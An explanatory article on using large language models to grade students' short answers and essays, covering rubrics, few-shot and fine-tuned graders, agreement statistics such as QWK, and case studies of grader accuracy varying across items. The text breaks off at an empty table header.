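# Why a language model can grade one question well and another badly, and how to test whether a grader transfers

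## How does a language model grade an answer, and how is the grading checked?

Large language models now score students' written answers and the output of other models. A model whose scores closely match those of human experts on one question may grade the next badly, even when both questions test the same idea and share the same scoring rules.

Marking free text by hand is slow, so schools would like to automate it. AI developers have the same problem with the answers their models produce. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) describes the cost of human grading as one of the main bottlenecks in evaluating models. The same terms apply to both uses. An *item* is one question or task together with its *rubric*, the written rules for giving credit. A *response* is one answer to an item. The *grader* is the whole scoring procedure: the model version, its prompt,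 any examples in the prompt, the settings, and the rule that turns the model's output into a score. The *reference score* is the human score that researchers compare with the grader's score.

### From rubric to recorded score

Sun, Gombert and colleagues (2026), in *ALICE*, released 16,572 answers in German to 112 school questions in science and mathematics. For one physics item, students had to look at their measurements from a solar cell and derive two statements of the form "the more ..., the more ..." about how the cell is aligned. The rubric has three levels:

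- Level 0, incorrect: no such statement about the angle of the light or the lit area.
- Level 1, partially correct: one statement, about either the angle or the lit area.
- Level 2, correct: two statements, covering both.

One student wrote, in translation, that the more the angle differs, the more the measured values differ. The reference score is level 1. The answer connects the angle with the readings but leaves out the lit area. It also doesn't say whether the readings rise or fall. The three-line rubric doesn't require this, but it leaves some room for judgement, and a strict marker might want a direction.

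Sun and colleagues had a model score answers using a prompt with several parts. The prompt first tells the model to evaluate a school student's answer and choose exactly one level. It then states that a level applies only if the answer meets its required criteria, and that style does not matter unless the rubric mentions it. The rubric comes next, followed in some versions by the question and a sample solution, and finally the student's answer. The model must return a structured record with one field for a justification of one to three sentences and another for the exact name of the level. A program can then read the level, convert "partially correct" to a 1 and store it beside the reference score.

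This is *zero-shot* grading, because the prompt contains no scored responses. In *few-shot* grading, the prompt also contains *exemplars*, which are responses that a human has already scored, and the model's weights don't change. Gurin Schleifer, Ariely and colleagues (2026) used few-shot grading on Hebrew answers to two biology items in *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring*. This is also the study in which one model was the best few-shot grader on one item and the worst on the other. Their rubric lists ten things that a good explanation should contain, and they used a separate prompt for each of these criteria on each item. Each prompt assigned the model the role of an expert in biology assessment, described the criterion, and told it to give a 1 if the response addressed the criterion and a 0 if not. In the main comparison, the prompt then included five exemplars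 that met the criterion and five that did not, drawn at random from earlier students' work. The researchers ran every prompt three times on every response and kept the majority result. Each answer therefore took thirty calls to the model and received ten scores, each 0 or 1.

"Few" is elastic. *Interpretability from the Ground Up* (2025) describes a few-shot grader with ten exemplars for every score category.

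A *fine-tuned* grader is a model that has been trained further on scored responses, which changes its weights. To compare with the few-shot graders, Gurin Schleifer and colleagues trained a small Hebrew language model on the answers of 669 students. They built twenty classifiers, one for each criterion of each item. Such specialisation is common. On the public short-answer data reviewed in *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026), the best graders combine several models, each fine-tuned to a single question.

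The two examples also use different kinds of rubric. The ten-point biology rubric is *analytic*, meaning the marker judges separate criteria and combines the results. The solar-cell levels are *holistic*, so the marker makes one judgement of the whole performance. Sun and colleagues also had experts score the same answers analytically, for particular concepts and skills. Graders can differ in how many calls they make, too. Dev and colleagues compared making one call containing the entire rubric with making a separate yes-or-no call for each element on a list and having a program add up the results.

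### Tuning without training

Fine-tuning is the most obvious way to tune a grader to an item, but choosing a prompt can do it too, without changing any weights. If someone tries three wordings of a prompt on an item and keeps the one whose grades agree best with the human scores, they have tuned the grader to that item. Choosing a model, a set of exemplars or a pass mark by results on certain items also tunes the grader to those items.

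In the biology study, for example, Gurin Schleifer and colleagues ran two newer and more expensive models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, with a set-up tuned on OpenAI's GPT-4o. They tried GPT-4o with two, four, six, eight and ten exemplars, found that ten worked best, and then used ten with the newer models. The prompts also came from earlier work with GPT-4o.

Software can also tune the grading prompt. Dev and colleagues used a program that repeatedly rewrote the prompt to reduce its error on a set of artificial scored samples. The optimised prompts did worse than a plain rubric in a single call. The researchers attributed this partly to overfitting, meaning that the prompts fit peculiarities of those samples.

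Pass marks are the least noticeable case. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring*, Zhao and Li (2026) had models rate science answers from 0 to 4 and counted answers rated 3.0 or higher as correct. To compare the models with simpler text-matching methods, they used the cut-offs that best fitted the data. They were right to report the two sets of results separately, because only the first shows how well a cut-off fixed beforehand works.

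A *held-out item* is one that was not used in any of these choices. An item that was used is not held-out, even if the responses to it are new. For example, Sun and colleagues set aside 22 of their 112 questions entirely, and separately tested their fine-tuned graders on new answers to the remaining questions.

### Measures of agreement

With an analytic rubric the plainest measure is the number of criteria that the grader and the human scored differently. For ten criteria with human scores h and grader scores g, each 0 or 1, this is the L1 distance:

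L1 = |h₁ − g₁| + |h₂ − g₂| + … + |h₁₀ − g₁₀|

If a human scores a response 1110010100 and the grader scores it 1010110100, they differ on the second and fifth criteria, so the distance is 2. Both totals are 5, so comparing totals would show perfect agreement. But a student who wanted to know what the answer was missing would get wrong information on two points.

Where there is a single score per response, *mean absolute error* (MAE) is the average size of the miss over n responses:

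MAE = (|g₁ − h₁| + … + |gₙ − hₙ|) / n

If the human gave five responses 2, 1, 0, 2, 1 and the grader gave 1, 1, 1, 2, 0, the misses are 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and the MAE is 0.6. Dividing by the two available points gives 0.3, which can be compared with results on items worth more points. Because MAE drops the sign of each miss, *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026) also uses a signed bias, the average of g − h. *Severity* is the negative of that bias, or how far the grader scores below the human on average, which is 0.2 in this example.

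Small differences in severity matter when there is a pass mark. Zhao and Li used GPT and Qianwen, a Chinese model, to grade the same 996 responses. GPT gave an average of 2.16 points and Qianwen gave 1.99. With the pass mark at 3.0, GPT passed 69 percent of the officially correct responses and Qianwen passed 50 percent.

Neither MAE nor severity tests whether the grader puts better work above worse. A *rank correlation* does. Spearman's version replaces the scores by ranks and takes the difference d between the two ranks of each response. Without ties:

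ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

It runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse order. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, illustrate the point with five essays whose reference marks are 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20. A marker who hands out the same five marks in reverse matches the human average and spread exactly. The rank differences are 4, 2, 0, 2 and 4, their squares add up to 40, and ρ = 1 − 240/120 = −1. Two more imaginary markers complete the picture:

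| Marker | Marks for the five essays | Average | MAE | Spearman's ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 12, 14, 16, 18, 20 | 16 | | |
| Reversed | 20, 18, 16, 14, 12 | 16 | 4.8 | −1 |
| Severe | 9, 11, 13, 15, 17 | 13 | 3.0 | 1 |
| Same mark for everyone | 16, 16, 16, 16, 16 | 16 | 2.4 | undefined |

The marker who does not distinguish between essays at all has the lowest error. The severe marker ranks the essays perfectly but has a higher MAE, even though adding three points to every mark would remove the error entirely. Yeadon and colleagues found something close to the last row in practice. On 55 scripts of physics essays, including exemplars in the prompt brought the models' average mark near the human average and narrowed the spread, but the rank correlation stayed near zero.

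Correlation has the opposite weakness. It measures association, so it can be high even when the actual scores are far apart, as *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025) points out.

*Quadratic weighted kappa* (QWK) is the usual compromise. It compares the disagreement between two markers with the disagreement that chance would produce if each kept their own mix of scores but assigned them without regard to the other's. Larger misses weigh more, by the square of their size. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) gives the standard formula:

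QWK = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼ Oᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼ Eᵢⱼ, with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / (N − 1)²

O is the observed table of scores, E the table expected by chance, and N the number of score levels. On a three-level item like the solar-cell question, a miss of one level weighs 1/4 and a miss of two levels weighs 1. Suppose a human and a grader score twenty responses as follows, with the counts expected by chance in brackets (row total times column total, divided by twenty):

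| | Grader 0 | Grader 1 | Grader 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human 0 | 4 (1.5) | 1 (2.5) | 0 (1.0) | 5 |
| Human 1 | 1 (3.0) | 8 (5.0) | 1 (2.0) | 10 |
| Human 2 | 1 (1.5) | 1 (2.5) | 3 (1.0) | 5 |
| Total | 6 | 10 | 4 | 20 |

Four responses are off by one level and one is off by two, so the observed disagreement is 4 × 1/4 + 1 = 2. By chance, 10 responses would be off by one and 2.5 off by two, so the expected disagreement is 10 × 1/4 + 2.5 = 5. QWK is therefore 1 − 2/5 = 0.60. Exact agreement, the share of identical scores, is 75 percent. Agreement within one point is 95 percent, but a high figure is easy to reach on a scale with three levels.

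If the grader had given the one badly misjudged response a 1 instead of a 0, exact agreement would stay at 75 percent, but QWK would rise to 0.74. *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026) reports a convention that treats values above .70 as acceptable for automated scoring and values above .80 as strong, so changing the score of one response out of twenty moves this grader above the threshold for acceptable. *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) instead counts anything from .60 to .80 as "substantial", and warns that QWK also depends on the mix of scores and on the scale.

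Scores on this measure can differ widely between set-ups. In the ALICE data, GPT-5-mini reached .67 on the overall performance levels when the prompt contained the rubric's descriptions and .32 when it contained only the levels' names. For essays, *Specialists or Generalists?* (2026) reports .57 for a zero-shot grader and .72 for the same design with exemplars.

### Consistency, correctness and the second human

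*Reliability* is how consistently the same response gets the same score when graded again. *Validity* is broader. The *Assessment Glossary* from NCME, the US professional body for educational measurement, defines it as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of scores for a particular use. A grader that misreads a criterion the same way every time is reliable, but its scores are not a valid measure of that criterion.

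Zhao and Li measured both properties on one set of responses. Each of their three models scored every response three times, and the intraclass correlation of the averaged runs, a reliability coefficient with a maximum of 1, ranged from .977 to .992. Agreement with the official labels at the fixed pass mark, measured by plain chance-corrected kappa, ranged from .49 to .59. The two figures are on different scales, and part of the shortfall in agreement comes from the placement of the pass mark, since GPT scored a randomly chosen correct response higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one about 91 percent of the time. Still, no number of repeat runs would have revealed the disagreement with the labels. For the same reason, the majority vote over three calls in the biology study can remove random variation but not a consistent misreading.

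Checking validity therefore needs something outside the grader, nearly always a human score. Human scores contain error too. In the study by Yeadon and colleagues, all three markers agreed on only 77 percent of short physics answers, most of them worth one or two marks. Even an excellent grader cannot agree perfectly with a noisy reference, so researchers ask a second expert to score the same responses. The agreement between the two people shows roughly how much agreement the item and its rubric allow. ETS, the American testing organisation, lists the gap between grader-human QWK and human-human QWK among the most widely used checks on automated scoring, along with QWK itself and the standardised difference between average scores.

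The level of expert agreement against which a grader is judged varies by task, sometimes within one subject. For chemistry answers in the ALICE data, experts agreed with each other at a QWK of .86 when they scored concepts and .65 when they scored skills such as reasoning from evidence. A grader with a QWK of .65 would match the experts on skills but fall well short of them on concepts.

In the biology study, the two experts differed on an average of only 0.20 of the ten criteria per response for one item and 0.29 for the other. These are very demanding benchmarks. The experts agreed so closely partly because the first had written the rubric, the second had scored answers with it some years earlier, and they went over it together before the second began. The few-shot graders had the written instructions and at most ten exemplars per criterion.

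## When was one model both the best and the worst grader?

In the biology study by Gurin Schleifer and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was the most accurate few-shot grader on a question about smoking and the least accurate, by a wide margin, on a question about anaemia. The two questions share a subject, a rubric and typical student mistakes, and every other grader in the study did about equally well on both.

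### Two questions with one explanation

Both items ask students to explain an effect on physical exercise. For smokers, the cause is carbon monoxide, which binds to haemoglobin, the protein in red blood cells that carries oxygen. For people with anaemia, it is a shortage of red blood cells or haemoglobin. From there the explanation is the same: less oxygen reaches the cells, cellular respiration slows down, and the body has less energy for exercise. Gurin Schleifer, Beigman Klebanov and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer-based Hebrew NLP models for Short Answer Scoring in Biology*, list ten criteria that apply to both items:

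1. Haemoglobin or red blood cells carry oxygen.
2. The oxygen level in the body changes.
3. The oxygen level in the cells changes.
4. Oxygen is a reactant in cellular respiration.
5. Cellular respiration produces energy, in the form of the molecule ATP.
6. The rate of cellular respiration changes.
7. The answer uses the term "cellular respiration".
8. The amount of energy or ATP changes.
9. The answer uses the term "energy" or "ATP".
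10. Exercise consumes energy.

One student wrote that carbon monoxide binds to haemoglobin, so less oxygen binds to it, and that this affects cellular respiration. Respiration slows, the cells generate less energy, and they don't have enough for physical activity. The experts gave credit for criteria 6 to 10 and none for criteria 1 to 5. They wanted the student to state that red blood cells bring oxygen to the cells and that respiration uses it.

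The experts marked this answer strictly. The student says that less energy is generated because respiration slows down, which seems to imply that respiration produces energy, but the experts gave no credit for criterion 5. A marker who accepted implied links might have given credit for criteria 1, 4 and 5. That marker would score the answer 8 instead of 5 and disagree with the experts on three of the ten criteria.

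The resemblance between the items goes beyond the rubric. *Anna Karenina Strikes Again* (Gurin Schleifer, Beigman Klebanov and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers sorted the answers of 669 students into profiles by the criteria they met. The same kinds of conceptual error turned up on both items, and individual students tended to make the same kind of error on each. Answer lengths were also similar, averaging 55 words on smoking and 48 on anaemia. The items are about as closely matched as someone reusing a grader on a second question could expect.

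### The scores on 152 new answers

In the 2026 study those answers served as training data, and the graders scored 152 others on each item. The researchers counted the criteria on which each grader differed from the first expert. These are the averages, out of ten criteria:

| Grader | Smoking | Anaemia, as printed | Anaemia, recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human expert | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
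| Fine-tuned Hebrew model | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, ten exemplars | 0.91 | 4.57 | 3.86 |
| GPT-4o, ten exemplars | 1.40 | 1.38 | 1.38 |
| GPT-5.2, ten exemplars | 1.66 | 1.42 | 1.42 |

The overall average in the last column is the plain mean of eleven averages from the paper, one for the responses at each reference score from 0 to 10. A score that few students got therefore counts as much as a common one. The recomputed means match every printed average except two, both on the anaemia item. Claude's mean is 3.86, not the printed 4.57, and the fine-tuned model's is 0.97, not the printed 0.88. Claude is the worst grader of the anaemia item on either figure. The text below uses 3.86 because it agrees with the detailed results.

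Claude's failure on the anaemia item was specific to this pairing of grader and item. Both GPT models graded anaemia slightly better than smoking, and the second expert and the fine-tuned model did only slightly worse, so the item was not harder to grade in general. Nor was Claude a poor grader in general, since it made about a third fewer errors than GPT-4o on smoking. This is called a *grader-by-item interaction*, the part of a grader's accuracy that neither the grader's overall quality nor the item's overall difficulty explains. The interaction is very large here, since Claude made 0.49 fewer errors per response than GPT-4o on smoking and 2.48 more on anaemia.

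Anyone who had tested the three models only on the smoking item would have picked Claude, with no warning that it would grade the other item badly. Release date would not have been a good guide either, because OpenAI's newer model, GPT-5.2, did no better than GPT-4o on either item when both models had ten exemplars.

### More exemplars helped, up to a point

The researchers also varied the number of exemplars for GPT-4o, always with equal numbers of responses that met the criterion and responses that did not. The average number of errors fell, though not steadily:

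| GPT-4o exemplars per prompt | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | 1.89 | 1.50 | 1.51 | 1.58 | 1.40 |
| Anaemia | 2.01 | 1.69 | 1.47 | 1.48 | 1.38 |

On smoking, nearly all of the gain came when the number of exemplars rose from two to four, while on anaemia it took six exemplars to get nearly all of it. Changes after that are small enough that a different random draw of exemplars might reorder the results.

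The extra exemplars helped with partly correct answers. On answers about smoking that met five of the ten criteria, GPT-4o made 3.5 errors with two exemplars per criterion and 2.4 with ten. On answers that met all ten criteria, it made almost no errors with any number of exemplars.

### Partly correct answers caused most of the errors

Gurin Schleifer and colleagues call this pattern, their main finding, mid-range degradation. On the smoking item, GPT-5.2 differed from the expert on an average of 0.09 criteria when answers met all ten, 1.10 when they met none, and 2.96 when they met six. The researchers tested six GPT set-ups (GPT-5.2, and GPT-4o with five different numbers of exemplars) on both items. For reference scores from 4 to 7, the average difference was more than two criteria in 47 of the 48 combinations of set-up, item and score.

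The second expert's disagreement with the first was at most 0.67 at any score on either item, and it did not peak in the middle. So partly correct answers were not inherently ambiguous to people who knew the rubric well, and noise in the reference scores cannot be the main reason for the models' errors. The fine-tuned model fell in between, with at most 1.5 errors at any score.

The researchers suggest that answers in the middle of the range are harder to grade because answers at the extremes give clearer signals. An answer that meets no criteria may barely mention the mechanism, and one that meets all ten spells out every step. Partly correct answers mention some steps and imply others, as the answer about carbon monoxide does, so a marker has to decide repeatedly whether an implication is enough. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it. They also don't report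 whether the errors in the middle were mostly unearned credit or missed credit, a question they list as future work.

Their 2024 paper found a different problem with weaker answers. There they used a Hebrew language model to turn each answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the text, and measured how close the embeddings were to each other. Correct answers lay close together. Wrong answers were scattered, and tended to be closer to the correct answers than to other answers with the same kind of error. The title refers to the opening of Tolstoy's novel, in which happy families are all alike and each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. When a standard clustering method tried to recover the student profiles from the embeddings, it did best on the profile that contained the correct answers. (F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, was 0.60 and 0.67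 for that profile on the two items, and at most 0.40 and 0.47 for any other.)

The scatter follows a different pattern from mid-range degradation. It grows steadily as answers get worse, whereas grading errors peak in the middle and drop again for the worst answers. A model can evidently identify answers that meet no criteria, even if those answers have little else in common.

Gurin Schleifer and colleagues conclude that accuracy in the middle depends on *task-specific adaptation*, meaning how much scored material from the item a grader has been given. The exemplar experiment supports this, since it changed the number of exemplars and kept the model the same. The comparison between fine-tuned and few-shot graders is weaker evidence because those graders differ in both model type and amount of data. The conclusion is also complicated by Claude's results on the smoking item, where changing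 the model helped about as much as adding hundreds of training examples. With the same ten exemplars per criterion as the GPT models, Claude made between 1.2 and 1.6 errors on answers with reference scores from 4 to 7, about half as many as GPT-5.2. At a score of 7, it was more accurate than the model trained on 669 answers.

The pattern matters because students in the middle are still learning the topic and may gain the most from accurate feedback. The researchers propose a standard they call *quality-conditioned fairness*, under which a grader should be about equally accurate for weak, middling and strong answers. A grader can fail this standard and still be accurate on average, particularly in a class with many very good or very poor answers.

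### How Claude's errors were distributed

On the anaemia item, Claude's errors followed a different pattern from every other grader's. It made 5.57 errors on answers that met no criteria and 2.18 on answers that met all ten. The abstract in the proceedings of BEA 2026, the workshop on educational language technology where the paper appeared, states that all the AI models performed well on fully correct and fully incorrect responses, but that is not true of Claude on this item.

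At each end of the scale, a grader can make only one kind of error. When the reference score is 0, the only possible error is giving credit the student hadn't earned, and Claude gave these answers an average of 5.57 points out of 10. When the reference score is 10, the only possible error is missing credit the student had earned, and Claude gave these answers an average of 7.82 points. Its average scores for answers with nothing right and perfect answers were therefore only about two and a quarter points apart, instead of 10.

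The paper does not take the analysis further, but its figures allow a simple check. Suppose Claude made the same two kinds of error at the same rates on all answers, giving credit for 55.7 percent of the criteria a student had not met and withholding it for 21.8 percent of those the student had met. For an answer that meets k criteria, the expected number of errors is then:

E(k) = 0.557 × (10 − k) + 0.218 × k

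At k = 5 this gives 2.785 + 1.09, or about 3.9 errors. The observed figure is 4.00. The table compares the prediction with Claude's results at every score, next to two sets of results with the usual pattern:

| Criteria met, according to the expert | Claude, smoking | GPT-5.2, anaemia | Claude, anaemia | Predicted by constant rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 5.57 | 5.57 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 4.90 | 5.23 |
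| 2 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 5.14 | 4.89 |
| 3 | 1.27 | 1.43 | 4.38 | 4.55 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.50 | 4.25 | 4.21 |
| 5 | 1.30 | 2.33 | 4.00 | 3.88 |
| 6 | 1.61 | 2.61 | 4.06 | 3.54 |
| 7 | 1.22 | 2.59 | 3.50 | 3.20 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 1.32 | 2.70 | 2.86 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.76 | 2.52 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0 | 2.18 | 2.18 |

The prediction uses only the first and last rows, and it is within about half an error at every score except 9. The same method fails for GPT-5.2. Its errors at the two ends predict 0.36 errors at a score of 5, but it made 2.33. GPT-5.2 was accurate on easy answers but much less so on partly correct ones. Claude's errors on anaemia fell almost in a straight line as students met more criteria, with no peak in the middle. This happens when a grader gives credit too freely, because each criterion a student meets leaves less unearned credit to give.

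Claude gave credit for about 78 percent of the criteria that students had met and 56 percent of those they had not. A grader that ignored the answers would have the same percentage for both. Claude was somewhat better than that, but not by enough to be useful. On answers that met six or more criteria, giving every student full marks would have produced fewer errors than Claude did.

The 56 percent figure is a rough estimate because few students scored 0. The language models' averages in that row are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that there were only seven such answers. The next row supports the estimate, however. An answer that meets one criterion can lose at most one point, so at least 3.90 of the 4.90 errors in that row must be unearned credit. That is at least 43 percent of the nine criteria those students missed.

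The other weakness concerns the bottom row and the misprinted average. Claude's printed average of 4.57 would be correct if the last figure were 10.00 instead of 2.18, but then Claude would have given every perfect answer zero. That would be strange when its error was only 1.76 on answers one point short of perfect. A straight line fitted to the other ten rows also gives an error of about 2.1 at a score of 10, so 2.18 is probably right and the average wrong. The fine-tuned model's printed average would also be correct if its figure for perfect answers were 0.18 instead of 1.18, so the 1.18 looks like a typing error.

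### What could have caused it

Gurin Schleifer and colleagues call Claude's behaviour "erratic" but do not give a cause. They acknowledge that the prompts came from work with GPT-4o and that prompts tailored to each model might have produced different results.

A single faulty prompt can't explain these errors, because each criterion had its own prompt and could add at most one error per response. To average 5.57 unearned points, Claude must have given unearned credit on at least six of the ten criteria. It must also have withheld earned credit on at least three. Two of the ten criteria only require the student to use a particular term, which is easy to check. In the 2023 paper, even a small fine-tuned model agreed almost perfectly with the experts on whether answers to the anaemia item contained "cellular respiration" (a chance-corrected kappa of .96). If Claude handled those two criteria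 correctly, it gave unearned credit on about 70 percent of the decisions about the other eight.

With some of the prompts, Claude may have given nearly the same score whatever the student had written. Suppose it always gave credit on five or six criteria, always refused it on two, and graded the others perfectly. The averages would look much the same as if it had graded all ten criteria badly. The remedies would differ, because in the first case someone could fix the faulty prompts and keep the rest.

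Earlier work on these questions shows how an average can hide this kind of failure. In the 2023 paper, Gurin Schleifer and colleagues trained graders on two of three items (smoking, anaemia and travel to high altitudes) and tested them on the third. The average kappa on the unfamiliar item was between .61 and .68, which they thought might be good enough for classroom feedback. But on one criterion, whether the student mentions a change in the oxygen bound to haemoglobin or red blood cells, kappa was .00 for smoking and .01 for altitude. Graders trained on the item itself had reached .72 and .61. The researchers pointed out that this criterion applied to only two of the three items, so the grader could learn it from only one item and may have learned the details of that item instead.

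The exemplars could also have misled Claude, but only if several random draws were unlucky. A draw might suggest the wrong rule if, for instance, all the answers that met a criterion happened to be long and a model took length as the sign. Each criterion had its own set of exemplars, so at least six sets would have to have been misleading on one item and hardly any on the other. If GPT-5.2 received the same exemplars, they would also have to have misled Claude without affecting GPT-5.2.

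A third possible explanation is that the prompts were written for another model. The published example does not define what makes a criterion "present" in a response, and a model that counted implied statements would give too much credit. But Claude did very well with the smoking prompts, which have the same structure, so a general mismatch between Claude and this style of prompt can't explain the result. The problem would have to be something specific to anaemia, such as the wording of the individual criteria.

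A technical mistake could also produce similar figures. A program might have misread some of Claude's outputs or paired some scores with the wrong students. A partial mix-up of students is possible, but a complete one is unlikely. If the scores were unrelated to the answers, the rates of unearned and missed credit would add up to about 100 percent, but they add up to 78.

The easiest way to narrow this down is to use Claude's existing scores to count four outcomes for each criterion: credit rightly given, credit wrongly given, credit rightly refused and credit wrongly refused. A stuck prompt would show up as a row in which nearly all the scores are 1 or nearly all are 0. Reading a few dozen raw outputs next to the students' answers would expose most technical mistakes.

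If neither turned up the cause, the next step would be to draw new exemplars several times while keeping the rest of the prompt fixed. An error rate that changed a lot between draws would suggest the exemplars were the cause, while a steady rate would rule them out. Someone could then rewrite the anaemia instructions for Claude, test them on answers not used in the rewriting, and give GPT-4o the same new prompts. If only Claude improved, the old wording had probably suited GPT-4o but not Claude. If both improved, the old wording was poor for both models and had affected Claude's grading more.

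Cost may be why the study tried only one version. Running GPT-5.2 and Claude on both items cost about $1,000, so testing a new set of exemplars with one model on one item would cost roughly $250 if the two models cost about the same. Each such test takes 4,560 calls, for 152 answers, ten criteria and three repetitions. Scoring each answer once instead of three times would cut the cost to under $100, and an error as large as Claude's would still be easy to see.

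## How often does a grader's accuracy change between tasks?

Claude's failure on the anaemia item is one result from a study of two items. To find out how common such grader-by-item interactions are, researchers need to have several graders score the same items. If an item is harder for every grader, all the graders' results drop and the best grader on one item is probably still the best on the next, whereas an interaction can change the order of the graders.

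### Ten questions in eight studies

Hardy's meta-analysis is the largest collection of item-level results, with 890 QWK values from eight studies. All eight studies tested their graders on the same ten questions from ASAP-SAS, a public dataset of short answers by school students. Five of the questions are about science and five are about reading passages.

Hardy's statistical model treats each of the 890 values as a sum:

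agreement = effect of known features + (this model on this item) + (this study on this item) + (this training method on this item) + remainder

The known features include whether the item tests reading, how well human markers agree on it, and the size and type of the language model. The three terms in brackets are deviations from what those features predict. Suppose a study used GPT-4 on item 7 with a prompt and no further training. The first term is GPT-4's usual deviation on item 7 across every study that used it. The second is that study's usual deviation on item 7 across all its models, perhaps because of its prompts or the way it processed the data. The third is the usual deviation on item 7 when models are prompted without further training.

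For several of the ten items, the study and training deviations vary more than the model deviations in the first bracket, so the choice of language model is not what matters most for those items. Two research groups can therefore get quite different results from the same model on the same question. Claude had only one set-up on the anaemia item, so its failure there may be due as much to the set-up as to the model.

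The item-specific deviations improve the fit. When Hardy let the effects of item, study, model and training method depend on one another in pairs, the typical prediction error fell by about a third, from 0.15 to 0.10 on the analysis's transformed scale. The most detailed version, with a separate deviation for each of the ten items in every model, study and training method, needed 152 more parameters and did not fit clearly better (p = .06). Some pairings therefore work better than others, but there is too little data to determine the whole pattern.

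Language models also agreed less with human markers on reading items than on science items. How well the human markers agreed with each other made no detectable difference to how well the models agreed with them. For item 7, students read an 876-word story, name one character trait of a girl called Rose, and support it with a detail. Two human markers reached a QWK of .968 on this item, the highest of the ten, but the best specialised grader reached .734 and GPT-4 only .495. Some students wrote that Rose was "frustrated" or was caring for her sister. Human markers recognised these as a passing emotion and an action rather than lasting traits, but the models often did not. In informal trials, Hardy gave the models more detailed instructions, the full story and prompts to reason first, but saw little improvement.

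Close agreement between two people is therefore not evidence that a model can grade the item. The anaemia item, on which the two experts rarely differed, is also consistent with this.

Hardy warns readers to consider only the direction of the estimated effects, not their size, because features such as model type and vocabulary tend to occur together. The abstract nevertheless says that GPT-style models trail an older type, called encoders, by 0.37. The same caution applies to that figure, because in these eight studies every encoder had trained on scored answers, while most of the GPT-style graders worked from prompts alone.

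Two of the underlying studies are also flawed. In one, the results for item 3 looked like random guessing. Hardy could not reproduce them with GPT-4 or GPT-4o and concluded that the scores had almost certainly been matched with the wrong answers. Hardy reports excluding these results, but the total of 890 only adds up if they are included. Dropping both studies entirely left 490 results, and the two main findings held. Results were still worse on reading items, and human agreement still predicted nothing.

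Published results probably understate how much accuracy varies. Hardy found 75 studies that used these ten questions with pretrained language models, but 65 failed the entry requirements because they did not report QWK or left out some of the questions. According to Hardy, the studies that left out questions tended to omit the ones on which models do worst.

### Eleven models on four sets of essays

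The meta-analysis combines studies with different designs, whereas *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) had the same models score the same essays under the same conditions. Twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Alibaba's Qwen team each scored 977 Brazilian essays three times. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 became unavailable partway through the study, so only the other eleven scored the 1,400 English-language essays, also three times each. The English essays came from four sets in ASAP, an essay collection related to the short-answer one.

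Each ASAP set is one item, with its own task, rubric and score scale. Two trained people had scored every essay. The table shows how far five of the models scored below the average of those two people, as a percentage of each set's score range:

| Model | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 7 | Set 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.3 | 26.7 | 31.9 | 24.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 25.2 | 12.2 | 38.9 | 8.2 |
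| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.3 | 10.9 | 31.7 | 7.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.4 | 8.0 | 31.6 | 1.1 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 9.3 | 4.4 | 27.8 | 5.0 |
| Average of all eleven models | 24.1 | 14.3 | 30.7 | 8.3 |
| Gap between the two people | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

On set 8, Qwen3-32B's grades were below the human average by 1.1 percent of the scale, about the same as the gap between the two human graders. On set 7, they were below it by 31.6 percent of the scale. A school that had checked the model only on set 8 would have had no reason to expect such a large gap on set 7.

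The average model was also harsher on set 7 than on set 8, by 22.4 points, so only about 8 points of Qwen's 30.5-point change are specific to Qwen. Across all 44 published figures (eleven models on four sets), differences between the sets that all the models share account for 68 percent of the variation, and stable differences between the models account for 20 percent. The remaining 12 percent comes from particular pairings of model and set, along with a little sampling error.

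That 12 percent is still enough to change the models' order of severity. Qwen was the mildest of the eleven models on set 8 but the seventh mildest on set 7. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the harshest on three sets, but Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were harsher on set 7. None of these changes is nearly as large as the one in the anaemia result. The figures also depend on the prompt, since the models' order in English changed when Sunkavalli reworded the rubric.

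Total error, which includes more than severity, also varied between sets. Sunkavalli compared each model's root mean square error, which gives large misses extra weight, with that of a second human marker. On set 8, Qwen3-32B came slightly closer to the reference than the second marker did (2.63 against 2.74). On sets 1 and 2, even the best model's error was about a third larger than the second marker's, and on set 7 it was nearly twice as large.

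The models also treated strong and weak essays differently from one set to another. To rule out a statistical illusion, Sunkavalli sorted the essays by one human grader's scores and compared the models' scores with the other's. On sets 1 and 7, all eleven models became harsher relative to the human scores as the essays got better. Set 2 showed no such trend, and on set 8 the models typically became more lenient as the essays got better. A correction such as "add three points to every score" can therefore work for the average essay in one set but be wrong for the best and worst essays in another.

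### One rubric for eight essay topics

The Brazilian essays gave a very different result. They come from practice for the ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, and cover eight topics. The same official rubric applies to all of them, with five competencies worth up to 200 points each. Sunkavalli split the variation in the models' total scores into six parts. The last column converts each part into a typical size in points out of 1,000, by taking the square root of its variance:

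| Source of variation | Share | Typical size in points |
|---|---|---|
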